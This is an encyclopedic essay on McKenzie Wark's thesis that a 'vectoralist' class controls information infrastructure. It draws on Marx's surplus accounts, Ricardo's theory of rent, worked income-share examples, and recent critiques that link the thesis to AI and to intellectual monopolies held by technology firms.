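# The vectoralist class thesis and the concentration of capital and control through AI and robotics

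## Capital, labour, rent and class

When machines do more of an economy's work, the income from that work is divided differently. Some may go to buyers through lower prices, and some to the people who still work alongside the machines. The owners of the machines may keep the rest, or they may have to pay it to someone who owns something they cannot do without, such as a patent or a well-placed piece of land. Economists have argued over who gains since the first textile mills. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots have reopened the argument because they affect office work as well as factory work.

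In her vectoralist class thesis, the media theorist McKenzie Wark argues that a new ruling class holds power by owning the channels through which information moves, and no longer needs to own land or factories. (The spelling "vectorialist" is also common.) Much of her vocabulary comes from Karl Marx, and her account of one ruling class displacing another owes a good deal to the earlier economist David Ricardo.

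### Class and surplus

Marx used the word class to mean a position in production. The owner of a cotton mill owns the means of production, which are the plant, tools and materials used to make goods. The spinners own none of these, so they live by selling their working time to someone who does. The owner and the spinners therefore belong to different classes, whatever they earn. Wark and Gordon-Farleigh (2020), in the interview *Capital is Dead*, contrast this with the tradition of the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, which groups people by occupation and by their sense of doing the same thing. For a Marxist, people's class depends on who produces and who owns the product, whether or not they share that sense.

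In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx uses the weekly accounts of a spinning mill to show what the owner gains. The mill has 10,000 spindles and produces 10,000 pounds of yarn, which sells for £510. Cotton costs £342, wear on the machinery £20, the building £6, and coal, gas and oil £10, for a total of £378 before wages. Wages are £52. The remaining £80 is the surplus, which is what the workers produce beyond their wages.

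Marx sets the £378 aside because the value of the cotton and coal only reappears in the yarn. That leaves £132 of new value from the week's work, of which the spinners get £52. He calculates that in a ten-hour day the spinners earn back their wages in just under four hours and work the other six for the owner.

Marx held that only the spinners' labour created the new value, and that a machine, however capable, just passes on to the product the value it loses through wear. Most economists since the late nineteenth century have rejected this view. They count machinery as productive in its own right, and they treat part of the £80 as the return needed to persuade somebody to risk money on a mill. The two sides disagree about where the £80 comes from, but both can accept that the mill had £132 to divide after paying its outside bills, and that the workers got 39 per cent of it.

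The person who runs the business may not keep the whole surplus either. Marx's next example is a wheat farm in 1815, based on a contemporary estimate that he called very imperfect. For each acre, the labourers received £3.50 in wages (in decimal money) and the surplus was £3.55. Of that surplus, £1.40 went to the landlord as rent, £1.05 went to tithes and taxes, and £1.10 was left for the farmer and his lenders as profit and interest.

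For Marx, societies differ above all in how one class gets the surplus out of another. A feudal peasant who handed over part of the harvest could see exactly what he was giving up, but a wage worker is paid for every hour, so the division between the hours that cover the wage and the hours that produce the surplus is visible only in the accounts. Marx calls a way of organising production, together with its class relations, a mode of production. Capitalism is the mode in which owners of the means of production hire free workers for wages. Several modes can exist side by side, and Wark (2015) relies heavily on this point in *The Vectoralist Class*. She points out that *Capital* deals in a simplified way with two classes, while Marx's political writings describe societies in which remnants of feudalism and small independent producers persist around the capitalist core.

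### Landlords against capitalists

The division between landlord and farmer, which Marx passes over quickly, was central to Ricardo's economics. In the preface to *On the Principles of Political Economy, and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo divides the produce of the earth among three classes: landowners, owners of capital, and labourers. He says their shares change as a society develops.

In ordinary speech, rent is whatever a tenant pays. Ricardo narrowed it to the payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". If a landlord has drained a field and built a barn, part of the tenant's payment is a return on that investment, and only the remainder is rent.

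He explains the size of that remainder with three grades of land, which yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels) for the same outlay on labour and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays for it. When the population grows, farmers have to plough the second grade as well. A farmer is then equally well off taking 90 quarters from free land or taking 100 from the best land and handing over ten, so the rent of the best land settles at ten quarters. When farmers start ploughing the third grade, the rent rises to twenty quarters on the best land and ten on the second grade, though the landlords have done nothing new. In Ricardo's view, rent does not make corn expensive, because the cost of growing it on the worst land in use sets the price. If every landlord waived the rent, the price would stay the same and the farmers would keep the money.

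Later economists extended "rent" to cover any income from owning something scarce that others must use, beyond what it takes to keep that thing in supply. Ricardo had already seen that air, water and the pressure of steam would yield rent, as land does, if they varied in quality, existed in moderate amounts and could be owned. He added that the best machines would too, if each year's new ones were less efficient than the old. Since new machines are normally better, and manufacturers can build more of them, owning a good one does not usually bring in rent for long.

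Profit behaves differently from rent because capital can move between trades. Ricardo imagines a change of fashion from woollens to silk. The price of silk rises, and silk manufacturers earn more than the usual rate of profit. They borrow more and take on workers, while the clothiers borrow less and lay people off. Soon more silk reaches the market, its price drops back, and the extra profit disappears. Hardly any manufacturer has to change trades, because much of the capital that moves belongs to bankers and to what Ricardo calls the monied class, who are "engaged in no trade" and live on interest. Interest is what a lender receives for the use of money, and profit is what remains for the owner of the business after everyone else has been paid.

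Together, the two mechanisms give landlords and capitalists opposed interests. Ricardo illustrated this in *An Essay on Profits* (1815), a pamphlet against restrictions on grain imports, with an imaginary country that farms worse and worse land while wages stay constant and farming methods don't improve. As the capital employed on the land grows in value from 200 quarters of wheat to 1,880, the rate of profit falls from 50 per cent to 11. Total rent rises from nothing to 314½ quarters. Total profit peaks at 275 quarters and then falls to 205½, which leaves the landlords with about three-fifths of the net produce. Manufacturers' rate of profit falls too, because capital moves between trade and agriculture until both earn the same rate. Ricardo concluded that the landlord's interest is "always opposed to the interest of every other class in the community".

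That result holds only if good land can't be obtained elsewhere. Ricardo knew this, which is why he wanted free imports. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports, and from the 1870s cheap American grain pushed English farm rents down. A rent lasts only as long as the scarcity behind it, and this applies to patents and computer chips as much as to land.

### Dividing one company's revenue

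Modern statisticians divide income into a labour share and a capital share. For example, a hypothetical company sells £100 million of goods in a year.

| Where the money goes | £ million | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of materials, energy and services | 40 | neither share |
| Workers' pay | 36 | labour share |
| Depreciation (wear on buildings and machines) | 7 | capital share |
| Interest to lenders | 5 | capital share |
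| Rent to the landowner | 4 | capital share |
| Profit for the company's owners | 8 | capital share |

After paying its suppliers, the company has £60 million of income to divide, which corresponds to the £132 in Marx's mill. Workers receive £36 million, a labour share of 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent is the capital share, which people often mistake for profit. Only a third of it reaches the owners here. A rise in the capital share could come from higher profits for shareholders, machines that wear out faster, or higher interest rates.

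Even the £8 million overstates the owners' gain. If they have £100 million of their own money in the company and could earn 5 per cent on it elsewhere, £5 million is the normal cost of their capital and the remaining £3 million is pure profit. Rivals should enter the market and compete that £3 million away, as in Ricardo's example of the silk makers. If it lasts ten years, the company may own something its rivals cannot copy, in which case economists would call the income a rent. Or the accountants may have undercounted the company's capital, and the pure profit was never as large as it looked.

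A group's share of output can also fall while the amount it receives rises. In a passage reproduced online by Fordham University, Ricardo supposes that better machinery and farming double a country's output, while wages rise by only a half and rent by three-quarters, with the rest going to profit. If output starts at 100, with wages of 50, rent of 20 and profit of 30, it rises to 200, with wages of 75, rent of 35 and profit of 90. Workers receive half as much again, but their share falls from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent, so the claims that they gained from the machines and that they lost ground to them could both be true.

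### Concentration of income, wealth and control

Arguments about AI often infer concentrated wealth from a rising capital share, and concentrated power from concentrated wealth, but each inference needs an extra premise. If a company's hundred workers each own 1 per cent of its shares, and it buys robots, cuts hours and moves £2 million a year from wages to dividends, each worker loses £20,000 in pay and gets £20,000 in dividends. The labour share falls, but nobody's income changes. Income becomes more concentrated when a few people hold most of the shares, as they do in practice, so who owns the shares matters as much as the machines.

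Income is a flow, measured in pounds per year, while wealth is a stock, the value of what a person owns minus their debts. A young surgeon may have a high income and no wealth. People with high incomes can save a larger share of them, and those savings bring in further income, but this takes years and depends on saving rates, returns, taxes and inheritance.

Control is the power to decide what happens to an asset and what other people may do with it. It tends to go with wealth, though seldom in exact proportion. A founder who holds a tenth of a company's shares has a majority of the votes if those shares carry ten votes each and all the others carry one. A nurse whose pension fund holds stock in the same company has some wealth in it but practically no say in how it is run. Contracts and law can also give people control over plants they don't own. The holder of a drug patent, for example,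 decides which factories may make the drug.

Wark's thesis is largely about this last kind of control. In *Lifted AF*, Wark (2026) distinguishes a class that gets its control from owning the means of production from one that gets it from owning the means by which information travels. Wark also insists that the older contest between landlords and capitalists was just as real, because "rent is not profit".

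### Wark's main texts

The thesis is older than the current wave of AI, and its texts span 27 years. Wark (2024), in *A Hacker Manifesto, Twenty Years On*, recalls that she published the first version of *A Hacker Manifesto* in 1999 and that at least four publishers, including MIT Press and Verso, turned the book down before Harvard University Press published it in 2004. The 1999 version appeared online. Guillier (2024), in *Vectors Mutate*, notes that in 2004 a group of Harvard students was still building the first version of Facebook, and that YouTube launched a year later.

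Two essays in the art journal *e-flux* followed. *The Vectoralist Class* (May 2015) sets out a history of landlords, capitalists and the new class. *The Vectoralist Class, Part II* (Wark, 2016) turns to what the subordinate classes could do about it. Wark wrote *Capital Is Dead* (Verso, 2019) to revise some of the manifesto's main claims. *Lifted AF* (September 2026) reviews *Exocapitalism*, a 2025 book in which Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo argue that capital is detaching from human labour altogether.

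In *Capital Is Dead*, Wark (2019) draws on Ricardo for a precedent of conflict inside a ruling class, between landlords and capitalists. In her telling, the capitalists eventually won, by force in France and by assimilating the landlords in England. She combines this with Marx's distinction between those who own property and those who do not. Private property in land produced landlords and farmers, and private property in capital produced capitalists and workers. She then asks whether private property in information has produced another pair of classes.

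## Wark's account of the vectoralist class

Wark answers yes, at least for the sake of argument. She starts from the fact that any number of people can use a song or a drug formula at once, whereas only one farmer can plough a field at a time. Copying information also costs almost nothing, so anyone who wants to charge for it has to make it scarce first.

In *Capital Is Dead*, Wark argues that control over information depends on both law and technology. In the late twentieth century, patents, copyrights and trademarks, which had been separate and local privileges, became something close to absolute private property. Information also has to be transmitted and stored, so whoever owns the routes and the storage can decide who gets access. Wark calls this legal and technical apparatus the vector and its owners the vectoralist class.

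### What a vector is

Wark borrowed the word "vector" from the French theorist Paul Virilio, though she places her idea closer to the work of Harold Innis, a Canadian historian of communications. She describes a vector in geometry as a line with a fixed length and no fixed position, although a mathematical vector also has a direction. Similarly, a telegraph line carries a fixed number of words a minute, but its owner can run it between any two towns.

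Wark, in *A Hacker Manifesto [version 4.0]*, an earlier text, takes the word "vector" from epidemiology, where it means whatever carries a disease from one population to another, as water carries cholera. The telegraph, the telephone and television carry information in the same way. She divides the information itself into stocks and flows. An archive of old films is a stock and keeps its value for years. This morning's share prices are a flow and will be worth little tomorrow. Neither is any use without a vector to store or carry it. In the early text the vectoralists want to own stocks, flows and vectors, but by 2019 Wark thought that owning the vector was far better than owning the information.

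Vectors come in two kinds. Extensive vectors are the means of communication, such as telephone networks and the internet, and they carry information across space. Intensive vectors are the means of storing and computing information, and in Wark's account they speed up time. An imaginary clothing chain has 800 shops and contracts with 40 factories. Every night the shops send their sales figures over the extensive vector. By morning a computer has worked out which colours are selling and which factories should make more of them, which would take a roomful of clerks weeks. The chain may own no factories, but it has all the figures, while each factory has only its own orders. On this definition, a data centre running an AI model is an intensive vector.

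Finance is the oldest group among Wark's vector owners, because banks have always dealt in information about who can pay. It is followed by drug, telecoms and technology companies. She also includes Nike, which sells a brand, and Walmart and Amazon, which compete over logistics. She adds the oil companies, in part, because they trade on knowledge of where oil might be. Wark notes that Apple and Google leave the manufacture of their products to contractors, whom she treats as a subordinate class of capitalists.

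In *A Rave Just for Friends*, a Kunstkritikk interview from the time of the Covid vaccines, Wark offers the drug companies as a plain example. She says they hold the patent and the brand while subcontractors in places such as India do the manufacturing. That describes AstraZeneca, which licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, better than Pfizer, which made much of its own in Michigan and Belgium, so companies that own the information sometimes keep their factories too.

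Guillier argues that intellectual property was the vectoralists' main tool in 2004, when record labels and film studios were fighting file-sharers. Since then, Guillier argues, ownership of platforms, the sites and apps where people publish and find things, has overtaken it as the most valuable part of the vector. Guillier thinks the modern counterpart of a factory or a field is the platform, and that Wark was wrong to say it was copyright.

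### Three natures and six classes

Each kind of property has its own landscape, which Wark calls a nature. Farmland is the oldest. A farmer can improve a field but can't move it, so what grows where depends heavily on the ground. On top of this, industry built second nature, which consists of mines, railways, ports and factory towns. Goods, coal and workers move through it, but its shape still follows the harbours and coal seams. Information technology then added a third nature, a network in which nearly any point can connect to any other and connections matter more than distance. In *The Vectoralist Class*, Wark concedes that third nature is still partly tied to the ground, because data centres need a great deal of electricity, and water for cooling.

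Two classes face each other in each nature.

| Nature | What the ruling class owns | Ruling class | Producing class | What the producers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Fields and estates | Landlords | Farmers | Grow crops in a yearly cycle |
| Second nature (industry) | Factories, machines and materials | Capitalists | Workers | Make the same goods over and over |
| Third nature (information) | Vectors | Vectoralists | Hackers | Make new information |

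Unlike Ricardo's farmer, who hires labourers and keeps a profit, Wark's farmers are former peasants who lost their customary rights to the land and became tenants paying rent in cash. Wark calls the landowners who dispossessed them "pastoralists" in the early manifesto and landlords in the later books.

In *Information Wants to Be Free (But Is Everywhere in Chains)*, Wark (2006) first argues for a third pair of classes by analogy. She reasons that if private property has already produced two axes of class conflict, there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't produce a third. The analogy shows that a third pair is possible, but she needs the history of strikes set out below to show that it exists and matters more than the older two.

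Wark expects many of the fifteen possible pairings among the six classes to appear in politics as alliances of convenience. The ruling classes compete with each other but also strike deals, as English landlords and manufacturers did. She doesn't expect farmers, workers and hackers to unite just because other classes exploit all three. In *The Vectoralist Class, Part II*, she argues that they are separate classes with different roles in production, and that any coalition between them would have to start from those differences. She therefore rejects the idea that they form a "multitude", the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri's term for the exploited as one varied mass.

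### Getting round the strike

Workers in the industrial countries made large gains between the late nineteenth century and the 1970s, but then the gains stopped. In a 2015 essay, Wark explains this change in terms of infrastructure, while most accounts focus on political ideas or union leadership.

Second nature was a sparse network of very large installations. A steelworks depended on a few mines, one or two railway lines and a port, and it could not run for long without coal. A fairly small number of people could therefore halt everything downstream by stopping work at a narrow point. Wark attributes the eight-hour day, universal suffrage and the welfare state to this power to block flows, or the threat of using it, more than to any doctrine or form of organisation.

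The means of getting around the blockage came out of war. *Capital Is Dead* describes the American campaign in the Pacific as probably the largest logistical operation up to that time. Robert McNamara, who later ran Ford and then the Pentagon, learned from it. The American government kept funding research in computing and communications through the Cold War, and its scientists shared much of what they found before anyone thought of patenting it. By the 1970s, large Western companies faced militant workforces, flat productivity and strong Japanese competitors, and the technology was available to them.

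If a carmaker's only assembly plant is in Detroit and the workers there strike, the firm has no cars to sell and will probably settle. With computers and cheap long-distance communication, the firm can deal with plants in several countries, see the stock and orders at each, and move work between them. A strike at one plant then only delays the firm, while the strikers still lose their wages. Wark remarks that a machine that can work out the positions of ten thousand atoms in a protein can also plan a production system that avoids a troublesome factory in Detroit. Computers also helped the firm inside the plant by replacing some workers and making other jobs easier to fill.

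Wark adds to this familiar account of globalisation by describing what happened to the factory owners, who had wanted all this. The network that can route work around a striking plant can also route it around an expensive contractor. If the company that stitches the shoes asks for a bigger margin, the brand can order elsewhere, but the stitching company can't leave because its money is tied up in buildings and machines. In Wark's terms, capital beat labour with a weapon that belonged to somebody else, and power over the whole chain passed to the owner of the designs, the brand and the order data. She says manufacturers in Japan, then Korea, then China responded by acquiring brands and patents of their own and shedding their more routine plants.

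The sequence is plausible, but Wark only outlines it and does not measure any part of it. Governments also weakened unions directly, by means that did not depend on information technology, which complicates the account. British laws of the 1980s, for instance, restricted sympathy strikes and exposed unions to claims for damages. Wark dislikes explanations that appeal to free-market ideology, arguing that ideas need a material means to take effect, but legislation is a fairly effective means of putting ideas into practice.

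Networks also have bottlenecks. In 1998 strikes at two General Motors parts plants in Flint, Michigan, shut down most of the company's North American assembly because the other plants kept so little stock. Computerised logistics were well established by then, and they made the stoppage worse. The following year General Motors spun off its parts division, which is much closer to what Wark would predict. Information technology seems to have let firms eventually get round many strikes without making them immune to any particular one.

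Wark is pessimistic about blocking as a tactic. In the 2016 essay, she uses the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protest as her example and asks how anyone could occupy an abstraction. She also doubts the rival strategy of speeding capitalism up until it breaks, since no subordinate class can push the system faster than it already goes. She thinks the remaining option is for farmers, workers and hackers to design a different infrastructure together while living inside the present one. She is much vaguer about how they would do this than about why the alternatives fail.

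### What hackers make

A Los Angeles Review of Books interview, excerpted in *Interview with McKenzie Wark of A Hacker Manifesto*, gives Wark's definition of a hacker as anyone who turns information into intellectual property. The term covers scientists, artists, writers and designers as well as programmers, and a hacker in this sense need not break into computers or even use one. A chemist and a novelist may see no likeness between their jobs, but a company that deals in rights can price the rights to a molecule and a manuscript in the same way.

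A hacker alters existing information enough for it to count as new in law, meaning that a patent office or copyright court will recognise the result as something a person can own.

Marx's calculation for the spinning mill assumes that spinners turn out yarn at a steady rate, so it fits a hacker's work badly. Nobody can split a designer's day into hours that cover her wage and hours that go to the owner. She may think of the year's best-selling chair while washing up and then spend three months on a lamp that nobody buys. Wark's example is Don Draper, the advertising man in the television series *Mad Men*, who sleeps on his office sofa, wanders off in the afternoon and now and then produces a campaign worth a fortune. Wark concludes that the hours a hacker works bear no relation to the value produced. Hackers also work against the clock, but they dread having to make something different each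 time, whereas workers dread having to make the same thing repeatedly.

Wark locates the owner's gain in the transfer of rights, since it can't come from unpaid hours if hours don't measure what a hacker contributes. Some hackers are employees whose work belongs to the company from the start. Others keep the copyright or patent but need a publisher, a drug company or a platform to reach buyers, and have to accept its terms. Either way, they seldom keep much of the value. A few do, and Wark's example is Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google, whose success turned him from a hacker into a vectoralist. She adds that a start-up today is more likely to be sold to Google than to become another Google.

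The boundary of the class is blurred. In the early manifesto, Wark says that most educated office staff are still workers, who handle information as their grandparents handled cotton or metal. A job title therefore doesn't show whether someone belongs to the class. In a single week, the same programmer may do repetitive work maintaining an old payroll system and non-repetitive work writing a new compression method.

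Hackers also have divided interests, which Wark thinks is one reason they rarely see themselves as a class. They need other people's information to be free because they use it as raw material, but they want their own to be property because they earn their income from it.

### Keeping hackers in line

Wark's 2015 essay describes four ways in which vectoralists control hackers, the people whose ideas they depend on. One is to pay a small elite very well, often in shares, so that they identify with the company and not with other hackers. Another is to make the rest of the work routine. Her example is object-oriented programming, a style of writing software as self-contained blocks. A manager can give each block to a different person while a few specialists keep control of the overall design.

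Another method is to get work done for free. Outsourcing moves a job to cheaper staff abroad, while what Wark calls in-sourcing gives it to anyone who will do it unpaid. People who review restaurants on a website, for example, do work that a guidebook used to pay for. The last resort is criminal law, and hackers who release information that others own may face prison or exile.

The unpaid work has grown most in importance. Wark admits that when she wrote the manifesto, she expected the owners of information to keep restricting access to it, and did not foresee companies that would encourage people to share freely and then collect the results in bulk. In the *Kunstkritikk* interview, she calls this a perverse exploitation of communism because it relies on people's wish to give things to one another.

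It also fits poorly into the scheme of six classes. Someone who walks down the street with a phone in her pocket supplies data to several companies, but she creates nothing that could be patented or copyrighted, so by Wark's definition she isn't a hacker. Since she earns no wage, it is hard to call her a worker either. Wark borrows the term "free labour" from the media theorist Tiziana Terranova to cover such cases, and describes it as something of a placeholder.

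In 2019 Wark observed that new algorithms designed by some hackers were making other hackers' jobs routine, but she did not take the point much further. An AI model that can write a passable advertisement or a working program does part of the work by which she defines the hacker class. In the 2015 and 2019 texts, she doesn't discuss what would happen to hackers if vectoralists came to need far fewer of them.

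### How much the thesis claims

Wark's titles sound more certain than her arguments. *Capital Is Dead* states at one point that capitalism has ended and that something worse has replaced it, but it repeatedly calls its argument a thought experiment. Wark asks the reader to suppose that a new class relation has emerged and to see how much this explains. She told the *Kunstkritikk* interviewer that anyone who tries to pick up early signals of the future is "very likely to be wrong".

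When Wark states the thesis carefully, it has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that information has become a form of property with its own owners and non-owners. A vectoralist class could then exist as one ruling group among several, which few people would find shocking. A stronger version is that this class forms a new layer on top of capitalism and tries to control what lies beneath. The strongest is that it already dominates landlords and capitalists, so capitalism survives as a subordinate part of some other system. Wark qualifies this last version with a "maybe" in some passages but not in others.

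She also limits the claim geographically, saying it may hold only for what she calls the overdeveloped world, chiefly Europe and the United States. Elsewhere landlords are still taking common land from peasants, and she thinks the struggle between labour and capital is still very active in China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam.

Wark acknowledges the objection that merchants and manufacturers always depended on information. She answers that people only began to describe capitalism in those terms after information technology had made the idea available, and that being a useful input is different from being the dominant one. But she gives no test for when information is dominant. Her list of vectoralists includes banks, shoe brands, supermarkets and, in part, oil companies, so it is hard to name a large firm whose success would count against the thesis. One reasonable test would be whether the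 owner of a design or the owner of a scarce factory gives way when they disagree over price. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether the class is new at all.

In the 2016 essay, Wark also wonders whether even the vectoralists have much power over what they have built. Drawing on the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, she suggests that people's past work hardens into an infrastructure that determines what everyone, including the rulers, can do next. If she is right, the vectoralist class profits from the system without really controlling it.

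### *Exocapitalism* and the 2026 restatement

Wark's most recent statement of the thesis is her review of *Exocapitalism*. In *Lift*, the abstract for a lecture on the book, Alonso Trillo and Poliks give its central claim that capitalism does not belong to human beings and governs itself. As Wark summarises it, the book treats capital as a kind of algorithm that can run on any host, formerly human society and now the computer, and that profits by trading across gaps between markets. Wark recognises this as an updated version of an old theory of merchants' profit, and it leaves little room for Marx's view that profit comes from labour.

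Wark is most interested in "lift", a company's effort to escape fixed costs and the trouble of dealing with people. For example, a hotel company that owns buildings has to heat them, repair them and employ cleaners. It can instead sell the buildings, license its name to whoever runs them, and earn money from the brand, the booking data and the finance. The hotels still need cleaners, but another firm employs them. The book describes IKEA as now largely a brand with a logistics and data business attached. It also discusses Boeing, which has tried to hand much of its manufacturing to suppliers, with mixed results.

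The companion idea is "drag". As capital lifts away, workers and governments try to attach themselves to it by remaking their own activities in forms it can use. The book's example is food stamps, which turn a public response to hunger into a stream of small payments. Financial firms can take a cut of these payments, so the attempt to hold on to capital helps it rise.

Wark says that what the book calls exocapitalism is what she has been calling vectoralism. It tends to detach from ordinary capitalism, with its factories and wages. She accepts much of the book's description but disagrees with its account of what drives exocapitalism.

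Wark's main objection is to how Poliks and Trillo explain history. In their account, capital moves of its own accord, and people get out of its way or get hurt. Wark keeps Marx's view that societies change through class conflict, so she sees lift as something particular groups fought for and might have lost. She also suspects that their view flourishes when workers' movements are weak. Similar theories appeared in France after the failed revolts of 1968 and in Britain after Margaret Thatcher's victories. She argues that capital looks all-powerful at such times because nobody is successfully opposing it.

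She also thinks that the authors conflate different economic systems. They describe a modern garment factory as a feudal entity, and Wark replies that it is simply capitalist. Plantation slavery was another system, because slaves lacked the factory worker's formal freedom to quit. Each system had its own kind of revolt, and using "feudal" for cruel conditions in general obscures those differences. Her own scheme depends on distinguishing the systems, because it places the vectoralists at the end of their sequence.

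The remaining disagreement is about where wealth comes from. Wark rejects the idea that trading across gaps can create value without limit. She insists that wealth depends on the farmers and workers who make it, and that hackers spent a very large number of hours writing the software that makes lift possible. She therefore leaves open how lifted a company can get, and thinks the view from the top may overstate capital's role. This puts more weight on labour than she did in 2019, when she said it was no longer helpful to set living labour against capital as dead labour. It also commits her to Marx's side of the old argument over where the £80 in his mill example came from.

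### The vector of machine learning

Wark's vector is a piece of infrastructure with an owner, while AI engineers use the word for a mathematical object. In a language model, a vector is a list of numbers (1,536 of them in one OpenAI system) that gives a word a position in a mathematical space. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, and the directions between them can carry meaning, so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to a point near "queen". Wark was using her term in the 1990s, long before language models made the other meaning familiar outside mathematics and computing.

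Some theorists now connect Wark's vectors with the vectors used in AI, which are lists of numbers. *LLMs and the Embedding of All the World* (Brunila, 2025) introduces an article that treats AI's vectors as a matter of political economy, under the name "cosine capital" (the cosine of the angle between two vectors is commonly used to measure their similarity). In *Vector Theory*, the digital-humanities scholar David Berry makes the link to Wark explicit. He argues that Wark's vectors gave their owners the power to move information, while AI's vectors give the power to transform it, because a company that trains a model turns everybody's language into positions in a space that the company owns. He calls OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic vectoralists in the most literal sense.

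The shared word "vector" doesn't make these companies vectoralists, since they would meet Wark's definition even if engineers had called their lists of numbers something else. Berry's stronger point is about what the companies own. The owner of a language model influences which words are likely to come next, whereas a telephone company carries a conversation without changing it. A company has less control if it releases the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, although, as Berry notes, most of the world can't afford the computers needed to run them.

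## How control of information earns income

The first copy of an AI model, a song or a drug formula can be very expensive to make. Because later copies are so cheap, whoever paid for the first one can recover the cost only by stopping others from using it free or selling their own copies.

### The first copy and the billionth

Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing an AI model. Each unit of use, a fixed bundle of questions and answers, costs it $1 in electricity and computing time. It sells a billion units at $5 each. Revenue is $5 billion and serving the customers costs $1 billion, so the company makes $2 billion after development costs.

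A rival then gets an equally good model for next to nothing, perhaps by stealing a copy, and the two undercut each other until the price is $1.20. If the first company still sells a billion units, it takes in $1.2 billion and spends $1 billion serving them, leaving $200 million, which is $1.8 billion less than it spent on development. It will probably keep selling, since each unit brings in 20 cents more than it costs to serve and the development money is already spent. But it is much less likely to develop another model.

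Even if nobody copies anything, selling more units lowers the price a company needs to break even. The company needs $3 a unit at a billion units and $2 at two billion, while a competitor with the same development costs and 200 million units needs $11. The biggest seller can therefore make a comfortable profit at a price that would put a smaller one out of business.

Whether the $2 billion profit counts as rent depends on how often such projects fail. If half of them fail and lose $2 billion each, the profits only offset the losses and are no higher than needed to keep new models coming. If nine in ten succeed, the average project makes $1.6 billion, and much of that is rent. Drug and technology companies tend to emphasize their failed projects when critics focus on the successful ones.

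Information also differs from Ricardo's land, where waiving the rent would leave the price of corn unchanged. If the model's owner stopped excluding people, the price would fall from $5 to about $1. This would benefit people who want to use the model but make a successor less likely.

The economist Cecilia Rikap (2024), in *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime*, draws on Joseph Schumpeter, who thought an innovator's extra profit lasts only until other firms imitate the innovation. Owners of information have found several ways to prolong that profit.

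### Patents and copyright

A patent normally lasts twenty years and binds even a competitor who works out the invention independently. Copyright lasts much longer, usually for the author's life plus seventy years, but it covers only the wording, image or code, not the idea behind it. Factories can make many patented pills for pennies each, so most of the price of a new drug depends on the patent. The price usually drops when the patent runs out and generic manufacturers enter the market.

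Drawing on the economist Ugo Pagano, Rikap describes how a patent excludes people more widely than a fence does. Someone who can't plough a fenced field can look for another, but a patent stops people everywhere from using the same piece of knowledge. Since people learn by using knowledge, a patent may also hold back later discoveries.

Copyright is easier to infringe than a drug patent because copying a file doesn't require a factory. In 1998 the US Congress extended copyright terms, and a year later Napster let anyone with a computer swap songs. Record companies sued and shut it down by 2001, but other services took its place. The industry eventually recovered much of its income through streaming, where listeners pay for access to a catalogue without owning copies.

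Some programmers also used copyright against its usual purpose. Guillier describes how the free licences on programs such as Firefox and LibreOffice require anyone who reuses the code to let others reuse it. Such a licence guarantees access, but Guillier points out that it does not affect who makes money from the result.

### Patenting what others helped to discover

The owner of a patent may not have done all the work behind it. Rikap calls a company an "intellectual monopoly" if it systematically turns knowledge into its own property, including knowledge it produced jointly with others and sometimes knowledge that others produced alone. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine had earlier used the term for the power that producers of ideas have over how others use them. Rikap distinguishes the producers of knowledge from its owners, much as Wark distinguishes hackers from vectoralists,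 though Rikap looks mainly at relations between organisations.

Microsoft had published scientific papers with more than 4,000 other organisations but shared only about two in every thousand of its patents, according to *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development* (Rikap and Lundvall, 2020). Of its more than 76,000 patents up to 2017, it shared 150 with other companies and 11 with universities. Amazon had similarly written papers with over 750 organisations but shared 13 of some 10,000 patents, none of them with a university.

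Rikap and Lundvall use interviews by the journalist Gabriel Popkin to explain part of the mechanism. Technology companies typically invite academics to apply for small grants once a year, and in one round Amazon funded 49 of more than 800 applicants. The researchers seldom share in the profits from products based on their work, and they get no access to the company's internal data. The company gets work from experts in many subjects for far less than it would cost to employ them.

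These figures show that the companies collaborate widely and very rarely share ownership. They don't show that any particular patent rests on joint work, since Microsoft could have made most of its patented inventions in-house. The joint papers are also open to everyone, including Microsoft's competitors. A stronger test would trace individual patents back to the papers they drew on. Rikap cites work that comes closer to this, which found that Roche, Novartis and Pfizer took sole patents on discoveries after publishing the related research with hundreds of other organisations.

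Gilead's own chemists made the Covid drug remdesivir, and publicly funded laboratories did much of the testing against viruses. In Social Europe, Cédric Durand and Rikap go too far when they use the drug as an example and say that Gilead patented it although it came entirely from university research with public funding. Taxpayers did pay for part of what made the drug valuable, and Gilead set the price.

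Rikap argues in *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems* that a company of this sort can plan more of the economy than it legally owns, because suppliers and laboratories organise their work around its needs. She has since extended the argument in *The Rulers* (Verso), which draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms. According to Jacobin's review, *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026), she finds that almost all other firms must pay "intellectual rents" to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

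### Giving it away and keeping the aggregate

Some of the companies that profit most from information give much of it away. Google gave phone makers its Android operating system for free, with Google search as the default, which brought in advertising money. Microsoft's code editor is also free to everyone. Rikap and Lundvall report that 19,000 developers were working on it on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2018, when Microsoft had only 7,700 registered developers there, so at least 11,300 must have come from outside the company. Microsoft earned its money from the private software around the editor, and in the same year it bought GitHub for $7.5 billion.

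Guillier calls companies that work this way "gateowners", in contrast to older gatekeepers such as record labels and publishers, which chose what to release and lost money if it failed. A video site lets almost anyone publish and sells advertising alongside whatever people watch. If a video fails, the person who made it bears the loss. Guillier therefore argues that the main source of value has moved from intellectual property to platforms and the data they collect. He offers no figures for this shift, and the claim fits Facebook far better than it fits a drug company. He accepts that platform companies still rely on patents and secrecy to protect their own hardware and software.

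A platform keeps competitors out mostly without copyright. Posts on a social network are often visible to anyone, and users could in principle publish them elsewhere, but their friends and readers would not be there.

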